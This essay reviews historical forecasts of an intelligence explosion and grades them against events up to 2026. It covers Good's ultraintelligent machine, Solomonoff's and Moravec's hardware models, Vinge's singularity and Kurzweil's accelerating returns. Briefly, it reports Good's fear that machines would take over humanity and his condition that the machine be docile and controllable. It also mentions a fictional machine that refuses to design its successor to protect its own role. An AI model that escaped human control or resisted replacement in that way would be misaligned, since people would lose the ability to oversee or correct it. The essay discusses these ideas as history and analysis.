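The space panel expected people to land on the Moon by about 1970, and they did so in July 1969. The study also forecast a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, neither of which happened. That timetable depended on federal money, and NASA's share of US federal spending fell from more than 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. The Moon landing did not generate the money for further missions, whereas chip makers could pay for each new generation of chips out of sales of the last.

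In the late 1990s the British economist John Kay reread the 1967 article and noticed how little had changed outside electronics. An airliner took about six hours to cross the Atlantic in 1969 and still did thirty years later. Fossil fuels still supplied most power, and few of the predicted changes in medicine and daily life had occurred. Kay thought that people had misjudged the general pace of change by looking at one extraordinary industry. He also said that Kahn and Wiener had not foreseen personal computers, which was slightly unfair because their list includes home computers and personal devices for data processing.

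Medicine is an especially clear case. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Drug companies had far better computers in 2000 than in 1967, but they still had to test compounds in patients to find out whether they worked. Faster computers also helped engineers design aircraft, but did not remove the fuel costs and sonic booms that kept supersonic travel rare.

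Anyone forecasting that rapid progress in one technology will spread therefore needs to identify what limits progress in each of the other fields, and whether the fast technology can remove that limit. Kahn and Wiener did neither for their trend of accelerating change. They came closest in item 76 of their list, where they predicted that computers would assist with translation, design, medical diagnosis and analysis, and serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". By 2000 computers did a great deal of calculation for scientists and engineers, but people still had to decide what to calculate, which ideas to try and what the results meant.

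## Machines that design better machines: I. J. Good's forecasts, 1959 to 1970

Kahn and Wiener expected computers to help researchers. A few years earlier, I. J. Good had predicted that machines would take over research entirely, including research on better machines. Good had worked as a statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he also consulted for IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, where he evaluated the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Such a network is made of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and learns by changing the strength of the connections between them.

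In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) gave the Perceptron a mixed review. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it, and the first contribution Good credited him with was choosing a good name. Near the end of the report, Good wrote that once someone designed a machine that was "good enough", people could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Machines would then handle all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would have to work.

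### The argument, premise by premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in its best-known form, which Vinge later took up. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it far surpasses them at designing machines.
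3. It could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is hard to dispute, and the second follows from the definition. The third is very plausible, at least for one generation. If people can design the first ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer should be able to improve on it, unless people have already reached the limit of what anyone can build.

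The fourth step does not follow from the others. An explosion requires the improvements to continue and to come quickly, and Good gave no reason why either must happen. Human intelligence would be left far behind even without an explosion, because the first ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, already far surpass it.

Good did answer two other objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on television in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it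 "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent for twice the cost.

### What "unquestionably" leaves out

Suppose the best human designer scores 1 on a scale of design ability and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 10. That machine designs one that scores 15, which designs one that scores 17.5, then 18.75, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but no machine ever reaches 20, twice the first machine's score.

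In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Jones's model, this premise can fail more mildly than in the example above, because machines can improve without limit while their percentage rate of improvement keeps falling.

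The pace of improvement also depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose returns do not shrink, and every machine is 50% better than its designer. If each generation takes five years, machines improve by only about 8% a year. If each takes a month, they become about 130 times better in a year, though this is still exponential growth rather than a runaway.

Good had some reason to expect machines to design better machines at a rapid pace. He thought computers were likely to run about a million times faster than the brain, and in 1959 he expected the first very good machine to be followed quickly by "a great many exceedingly good ones", which could presumably share the design work. But the machine he described was huge, expensive custom hardware, and even if its successor were designed faster, someone would still have had to raise the money and build it. Adding equipment to an existing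 machine, as he suggested, would have shortened the wait. Today's neural networks are easier to improve, because developers can retrain or modify one without building a new computer.

Good's remark about doubling the cost was a claim about returns on spending. He had made a similar claim in 1962, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. There he supposed that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would then cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. The idea is reasonable, since Newton's brain was not much larger than other people's. If the same held for machines, a little more spending would buy a lot more ability around the human level, and the loop of machines designing better machines would start strongly. Later rounds might still be less productive.

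### Four dates in eleven years

| Forecast | Event | Date | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972–1989) | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs a better one and sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century | No more than about 35 years for an even chance |
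| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 ± 10 | 24 years |

Good's 1959 estimate applied only if someone built the artificial brain within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not. The 1962 and 1970 dates come from Muehlhauser. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good also proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

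Between 1962 and 1970, Good's expected date moved from 1978 to 1994, so the wait grew from 16 years to 24. Over the whole period from 1959 to 1970, the wait stayed close to twenty years. The 1965 statement is hard to compare with the other forecasts because it gives a probability rather than a best guess. Someone who still expected the machine in 1978 could have made the same statement.

No ultraintelligent machine appeared by any of these dates, and the misses are large compared with the margins Good gave. Applying his factor of 1.5 to the 20-year forecast three times gives 67.5 years, which ran out in mid-2026, counting from his December 1958 lecture. Adding his ten-year margin to 1994 three times gives 2024. Good did not say how much probability his margins were meant to cover, but on any ordinary reading both ranges were much too narrow. He was more careful in 1965, when he claimed only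 that his forecast was "more probable than not". If he meant 60%, he should have expected such forecasts to be wrong four times in ten.

Good expected computers to get faster sooner than they did. In 1965 he wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by about 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and processors reached a billion only around 2000. This delay explains only part of his error, because the computers of 2000 were still far from ultraintelligent.

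Good was also more optimistic than most specialists. He predicted a wait of 24 years for a machine far above the adult human level of intelligence. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, in which 27% expected computers to reach the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

### What the machine would cost

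In 1959 Good suggested that a machine good enough to start the explosion would cost $100 million. His 1962 figure was 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. American consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then.

| Item | Original figure | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959: a machine that can design a better one | $100 million | About $1.1 billion |
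| Good, 1962: the machine that sets off the explosion | $500 million ($50 million to $5 billion) | About $5.5 billion ($550 million to $55 billion) |
| Good, 1965: simulating every neuron in a brain, at $10 each | $100 billion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Training xAI's Grok 4 model, 2025 | $490 million | About $500 million |
| Hardware of xAI's Colossus data centre, early 2025 | $7 billion | About $7 billion |

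Both xAI figures are estimates by Epoch AI, because developers seldom publish their costs. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that models costing around $1 billion were already in training, and he expected costs to reach $10 billion or more between 2025 and 2027. By that forecast, the cost of the leading training runs of 2026 would fall well within Good's 1962 range.

The hardware cost is probably the better comparison, because Good was estimating the price of a machine, and a training run uses a data centre for only part of its life. His central estimate is close to the price of Colossus, which is impressive for a guess made in 1962. But Colossus did not produce an ultraintelligent machine, so the match does not make his forecast correct, and his figure may turn out to be far too low.

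Recent training costs also count against his claim that doubling the price would turn ordinary intelligence into ultraintelligence. Grok 4 cost roughly a hundred times as much to train as OpenAI's GPT-3 had in 2020, or between six and seven doublings. During those years AI models overtook ordinary people at one task after another, but no single doubling took them from average human ability to far surpassing everyone at everything.

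Good was too pessimistic about funding. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". But he doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million to build it, a thousandth of a Keynes and about $3 billion in today's money. Technology companies spent several hundred billion dollars on data centres in 2025 alone, much of it for AI.

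### The machine Good described

Good's technical forecasts were much more accurate than his dates. At the time, many leading AI researchers were programming computers with explicit rules for logic and chess, but Good thought a different approach was more likely to succeed.

| Good's claim in 1965 | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The machine will probably contain a vast artificial neural network | Every leading AI model is a large neural network | Hit |
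| It will need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once | AI data centres run many thousands of chips together, each with thousands of arithmetic units | Hit |
| Tiny radio transmitters might connect its neurons | Chips store the connections as numbers | Miss |
| It will have an ordinary computer and a large information store at its command | AI models write and run programs and search the internet | Hit |
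| It will learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does | Models learn mainly by predicting text, then from rewards | Partial |
| Overlapping groups of neurons will physically represent meaning | Networks do spread concepts over many units, but not in the way he proposed | Partial |
| Designers need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both | Most of the progress came from better training methods, more data and faster chips | Miss |

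Good was unsure about parallelism. He allowed that a machine with reliable electronic parts might need fewer operations than the brain, whose neurons often fail. But he thought it wasteful to leave most of a machine idle, and he doubted that a machine working one step at a time could recall information as easily as people do.

Good's account of learning lacked the method that made large networks practical. In his scheme, a connection that helped activate or inhibit an artificial neuron had a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and one that went unused for a certain time had a small chance of becoming one step weaker. Modern developers use backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. It calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the network's error, so developers can adjust all the connections to reduce that error. The scale of training is different too. Good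 estimated that a person could learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, while developers train a leading model on trillions of words before they begin to reward it for good answers.

Good based his theory of meaning on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Good's theory, a word corresponds to a large assembly of neurons that fire together for up to half a second. When the assembly breaks up, some smaller groups within it stay active for a few seconds or longer. These "subassemblies" carry the word's meaning and help determine which assembly fires next. Each neuron belongs to many assemblies, so losing one neuron does little harm. Researchers also find concepts spread over many units in today's artificial neural networks, and units that take part in many concepts. But these networks have nothing like the assemblies that tire or the central control region that Good's theory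 required.

Good came closer to later practice in his discussion of how a machine could work out which words are related. People can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never seen the two together, because they know that "bus" goes with "fare" and that ferries resemble buses. Good suggested that a machine could find groups of related words by checking which ones tend to appear alongside the same third word. For document retrieval, he proposed calculating a list of numbers for every index term and document, then measuring relevance by how closely two lists matched. Information scientists developed a very similar method, latent semantic analysis, in the late 1980s, and language models also represent words as lists of numbers.

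Good claimed only that designers need to understand "more" about the brain or human thought, not that they must understand the brain before they can build the machine. In 1959 he pointed out that people might copy the brain's structure without understanding it, and in 1965 he thought the network could largely learn the meanings of words for itself. The grade is still a miss, because developers have built very capable systems without much new knowledge of how people think, and they understand only part of what goes on inside those systems.

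Good also got the order of progress wrong. He found a baby's ability to make sense of the world more remarkable than anything it learned later, so he expected "most of the struggle" to be building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. He was right that this would be difficult, but AI learned to write essays and prove theorems before robots could climb, grasp and improvise as well as an ape.

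### A long transition

Good wrote in 1959 that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many would then be very short. He supported research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

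The transition has been much longer than Good feared. Machines became useful at chess, translation, programming and many other tasks years apart, and long before any machine was ultraintelligent. Good was also wrong about funding, because this usefulness let investors see products and customers before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine.

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open theorems and led many fields, but they did not meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. The best people were still at least as good at some open-ended work, such as choosing the direction of a long research project.

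Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that far surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same loop, even if it was worse than them at other intellectual work. Designing machines also involves many separate tasks, including writing software, choosing experiments and laying out chips, and AI already does some of them at the companies that develop it. A feedback loop can therefore strengthen gradually, with people doing the remaining tasks, before any ultraintelligent machine exists. Good's argument describes the loop only after machines have taken over all of these tasks.

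### From survival to extinction

Good's 1965 paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gave little argument for this beyond saying that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve social problems as well as create them. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat links the claim to the nuclear danger of the Cold War and to Good's experience of code-breaking machines that had helped win a war.

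Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out this condition when they quote him. He acknowledged that the machine's enormous value might be negative, and that humanity might become redundant. In 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people.

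Good later came to expect the worse outcome. In 1998 he wrote an autobiographical note, in the third person, for a computing award. Barrat, who received a copy from Good's long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton, quotes Good as writing that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. The note suited Barrat's case, since his book warns about the dangers of AI, but he quotes it at length and explains where he got it, so it is reasonably good evidence that Good changed his mind. Nothing in the note suggests that Good had stopped believing in the explosion itself.

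### The forecast Minsky denied making

Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, may never have made the most dramatic runaway forecast attributed to him. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

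Muehlhauser gathered the evidence against the quotation. Two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied it soon after publication and wrote a rebuttal. He later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said Darrach had described demonstrations he could not have seen, because the team was changing computers during his visit. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, with suitable equipment and instructions, could explore the Moon alone for months, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

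However, *Life* printed the words as a direct quotation, and Darrach wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, many of whom asked for 15 years instead. Minsky was certainly optimistic in 1961, when he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Hindsight may also have influenced his account of what he believed in 1970. He recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. Muehlhauser had also not found a copy of the rebuttal.

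The evidence against the quotation is stronger. Minsky objected at the time, a witness disputed other parts of the article, and three to eight years is far shorter than any forecast Muehlhauser found in Minsky's own writing. Darrach also claimed that the other researchers all expected such a machine, and that 15 years was a common estimate. This fits poorly with the survey two years later, in which nearly three-quarters of specialists expected human-level intelligence to take more than 20 years. Minsky's 1967 book is a safer basis for judging him. In it, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but by the late 1990s it had not been.

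## Faster computers that speed up their own designers: Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge

Good predicted an intelligence explosion but never worked out how long it would take. Ray Solomonoff made that calculation twenty years after Good's paper. He was an American mathematician who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from the falling cost of computing and asked what would happen once computers could do the work of the people who were lowering it.

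### Infinity in four years

Ord gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those chips take over all the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

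The result is a singularity after four years. Good had not explained why the generation time should shrink, but here faster chips shorten it directly.

In Solomonoff's own model, cheaper computing leads to more researchers instead of faster ones. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, on a scale where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. His two equations are:

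dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first, the community grows by the amount spent times what the money buys. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster percentage rate. Solomonoff thought that human researchers alone halved the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and the equation reduces to the growth equation with r = 2. The community reaches infinite size after roughly 4.5 years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive.

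Solomonoff predicted a hundredfold increase in research capacity within about eleven years, rather than taking the infinity literally. He thought even that would be like having relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear bombs and computers all arrive in a single year.

### Which condition fails first

The sum comes to four years only if AI does all the labour, each doubling needs the same amount of research, and factories adopt each new design instantly.

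The labour condition was not met from the start, because people did the research for decades after 1985. It is also strict. If people kept even a tenth of the work and did it at their old speed, no doubling could take less than about ten weeks, so there would be no singularity.

The assumption of constant research effort is also false, but correcting it doesn't change the result much. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of chip density needed about 15% more research than the one before. If AI researchers doubled in speed each time, every doubling would take about 57% as long as the last instead of 50%. The total time for all the doublings would rise from 4 years to about 4.7.

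Factories are a much bigger obstacle. Suppose each two-year doubling includes a year of building and equipping plants that faster thinking cannot shorten. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching one year. In ten years chips would become about 256 times faster, compared with 32 times at the old pace. That is a large acceleration, but the growth settles into an exponential.

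Real factories are at least this slow. A new chip plant usually takes two years or more to build, and an advanced chip takes around three months to make. In Ord's version, the fourth doubling must be finished in three months, including the research. So if AI took over all the research, the factory condition would fail first, within a few doublings.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the argument doesn't need exponential improvement. Ord explains that speed only needs to grow with the square of the generation number. The generations then take 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to about 1.6 years. But a fixed manufacturing delay in each generation rules out a singularity in this version too.

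The simplified version also needs processors to keep getting faster, but clock speeds have risen little since about 2005 because faster switching produces too much heat. Chip makers have put more processors on each chip instead. More processors can run more AI researchers, as in Solomonoff's equations, but researchers working in parallel may duplicate each other's work. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued instead that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human colleagues have to talk.

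### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff counted the Dartmouth workshop as the first milestone in AI and described six more. He thought the next one, a general theory of problem-solving, could take from 1 to 50 years, but that 2 to 25 was much more likely. The dates below are based on that narrower range, with his "few years" between the third and fourth rows taken as three.

| Milestone | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
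|---|---|---|
| A general theory of problem-solving | 1987–2010 | No agreed theory |
| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 1992–2020 | Reached in the mid-2020s, with people directing the work |
| A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 1992–2020 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Near-human problem-solving in fields such as mathematics and science | 1995–2023 | Reached in mathematics and programming by about 2025 |
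| The capacity of the whole computer science community | 2005–2033 | Not reached |
| Many times that capacity | 2016–2044 | Not reached |

These dates are much more accurate than Good's, although most of the ranges span 28 years. Solomonoff was less accurate about how the machines would be developed. He called the general theory the most critical bottleneck, but developers built machines that read English and solve mathematical problems without one. He was right that such machines would have to learn English rather than rely on hand-written rules, and that copying a trained machine would cost very little compared with training the first.

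Solomonoff also estimated the timing of the loop from costs alone. He guessed that hardware with a brain's computing power cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, the cost of all ten thousand would fall to $100 million by 2025, and spending another $10 million a year would lead to the infinity point in about 2036.

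This calculation contains two large errors that partly cancel. The Cray-2, a leading supercomputer of 1985, cost more than $10 million and performed about two billion calculations a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than Moravec's later estimate for the brain. But over the next forty years, while people were still doing the research, computing became a few hundred million times cheaper rather than just a thousand times.

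### Moravec's brain-sized computer

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) tried to estimate the brain's computing power from measurements instead of guesses. He multiplied 40 billion neurons by a thousand possible changes a second and got about a million times the capacity of the computer that most AI laboratories used. He expected a million dollars to buy that much power within ten years. If software kept pace, machines would begin to think as well as people at about the same time. They could then work as engineers and programmers and improve their own hardware and software.

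Moravec compared AI to flight. Early aircraft designers struggled because their engines were too weak, but "with enough power anything will fly". He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on clever ways to save computing power when they mainly needed more of it.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates changed over the years. The table combines that account with the forecasts themselves.

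| Forecast | Power needed | Affordable when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations a second | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars, with an effort like the Apollo programme | Nobody tried |
| 1976–78 | A million laboratory computers, or just under 1 trillion instructions a second | Late 1980s, for $1 million | About 15 years late |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010, for $10 million | Early: a $6 million cluster passed this level by 2004 |
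| 1998 | 100 trillion | The 2020s, for $1,000 | Hit on speed, miss so far on memory |

Moravec based his 1998 figure on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) noted that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

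Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue performed like a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He took this as support because he thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

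The price forecast has done well. Grace (2015) found that computing cost about three times what Moravec's graph implied for that year, a small error on a curve that rose a thousandfold per decade. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at an official price of $2,000 (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money), performs about 105 trillion standard calculations a second. However, Moravec thought a brain-like computer would also need 100 terabytes of memory, and the card has only 32 gigabytes, about 0.03% of that.

 

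### Did intelligence follow the hardware?

Moravec's second claim was that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. He pointed out that AI programs ran on about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, even as computers became far more powerful, because laboratories bought cheaper machines and shared them among more people. When the power available to each program began doubling every year, machines started to recognise speech and drive long distances.

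The timing fits his claim, and later events also support it. Neural networks became the leading method for image recognition after 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips, and developers have since improved language models largely by using more computing power. But methods and data also improved in those years, so hardware does not account for all of the progress.

In 2005, supercomputers also passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 100 trillion calculations a second, without producing anything like a human mind. Moravec had expected their owners to reserve them for physics, but the amount of computation used to train modern AI is harder to reconcile with his estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would take a computer with Moravec's brain-level speed about 160,000 years. He foresaw that large central computers would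 train robots and copy the results into them, but he suggested machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, which would still need about 160 years.

In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if computing power drives progress, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. AI companies later concentrated computing power in a few places but also hired many more researchers, so their record is not enough to determine how much each contributed to progress.

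Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would acquire skills. He compared their growing abilities to rising water that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem-proving, with movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Machines mastered theorem-proving before they could move like people, the reverse of the order Good expected. But they could hold fluent conversations long before they could do housework.

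Moravec allowed a long gap between affordable hardware and human-level machines. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom also started from estimates of the brain's processing power, but he treated software as a separate problem and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Neither deadline has passed. The hardware forecast counts as a hit on speed, and the inference from hardware to intelligence counts as a partial hit.

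### Vinge's four routes

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, relied on Moravec's hardware curve for his 1993 forecast but did not assume that AI would come first. He listed four ways to create greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity.
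- Links between people and computers could become so close that the users counted as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human brain itself.

The first three depend largely on better hardware. Whichever route succeeded, Vinge expected the resulting minds to create still more intelligent ones ever more quickly. He compared the change to the rise of humans. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which happens in the real world, while people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and he thought faster minds would widen that advantage again.

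Vinge thought that enhancing people would probably be much easier than building pure AI, and that the internet was making the fastest progress. So far he has been wrong about both. AI has advanced furthest, and the internet has contributed mainly by supplying text for training language models. He also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played the first prominent match of this kind in 1998, and for some years such teams beat computers playing alone, but a human partner now adds little.

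In "Signs of the Singularity", a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge revised the list and added a fifth route, "digital Gaia", in which the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects form a superhuman network. The 1993 essay had mentioned embedded systems only as part of the network route.

### Two claims and a window

Vinge predicted in his abstract that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

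The thirty years after Vinge's talk ended in March 2023. In the body of the essay, he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within that time, which did not happen. His weaker claim, that the means to create it would exist by then, is harder to judge. The neural networks and data centres of 2023 led directly to the much stronger systems of 2026, but nobody yet knows whether the same technology is enough to create an intelligence that surpasses people overall.

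Vinge's wider window has held up so far. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In a note added to the essay in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2003) still thought the range reasonable. The event did not come before 2005, and as of December 2026 the window has four years left.

The human era has not ended, but Vinge's second claim has not yet failed, because he expected the end to follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. If today's systems already qualify, for example because of their mathematical ability, the claim looks weaker, since Vinge wrote of the world changing within a month or two of that event, or even a day or two.

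### The signs Vinge listed

The essay also describes what people should see as the Singularity approached, and what they should see if it were not going to happen.

| Sign | What happened by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching: machines take over higher and higher levels of work, until true technological unemployment arrives | AI does much professional work, including programming, but there is no mass unemployment | Partial |
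| Approaching: artists struggle to impress when anyone can produce spectacular images | AI generates realistic pictures and video from a short description | Hit |
| Approaching: radical ideas spread ever faster | Vinge gave only his impression that the delay had shrunk from decades to 18 months | Too vague |
| Approaching: the idea of the Singularity becomes commonplace | Politicians and company leaders openly discuss superintelligence | Hit |
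| Failing: hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate complex design work | Clock speeds levelled off because of heat, while computing power per dollar kept rising | Mostly absent |
| Failing: hardware is very powerful, but nothing "wakes up" and progress ends | AI capabilities have improved rapidly | Absent |

The signs of approach are weak evidence for a runaway, because they would also appear if AI became very useful and then improved at a steady rate. The hardware sign is more informative. Vinge thought progress might stall if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, because the computers of 1993 would then be as much as ten billion times too weak to match the brain. Machines have since matched people at many intellectual tasks, so a stall for that reason is now much less likely.

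### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used the halving argument as a teenager. Hanson had objected that making a mind smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in a mailing-list post that if computing power doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them, it reaches infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. He claimed this would be enough for any task, however its difficulty grew.

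That claim is wrong. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra work, and every doubling takes two years. If each needs three times as much as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years and so on. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why it would double every two subjective years.

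The post gave no calendar date, but Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", first written the same year and later revised, did. A passage quoted by Papworth, in *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, combines the halving series with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrives at 2021. Affordable hardware was close to Moravec's figure by then, but the date was wrong because AI systems could not replace human researchers.

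Some of his other early dates were goals. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and said he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. He also made forecasts, and later explained that he would once have given a range of 2005 to 2020. He got this range by widening his real guess of 2008 to 2015 until earlier or later dates seemed unlikely. No singularity had occurred by the end of 2020.

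Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person whose opinions he does not share. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses an imaginary conversation with Moravec to attack predictions of AI's arrival date based on the brain's computing power. The objection is good, since engineers may need far more or far less computation than the brain uses. But in the dialogue, Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010, while *Mind Children* gave that date only for a supercomputer with enough computing power. In the book, Moravec expected robots to match human perception and movement in the late 2030s, about half a century after its publication.

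## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his dated predictions

Solomonoff and Vinge expected progress to run away once machines took over improving machines. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built reading machines for blind people, thought technology had already been accelerating while people did the research. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traced this acceleration from the first living cells to the personal computer and projected it to the end of the 21st century.

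### A chain of S-curves

In Kurzweil's account, any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its physical limits. By then engineers have used it to develop a successor, which starts from a higher level. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before. Kurzweil's main example was computing, which had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

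Kurzweil put the feedback loop into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let A be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to A, and computers add to A at a rate proportional to their power, then dA/dt = kA, which is ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth accelerate, Kurzweil multiplied the right-hand side by N, the resources people devote to computing, so that the percentage growth rate becomes kN and rises for as long as people keep spending more.

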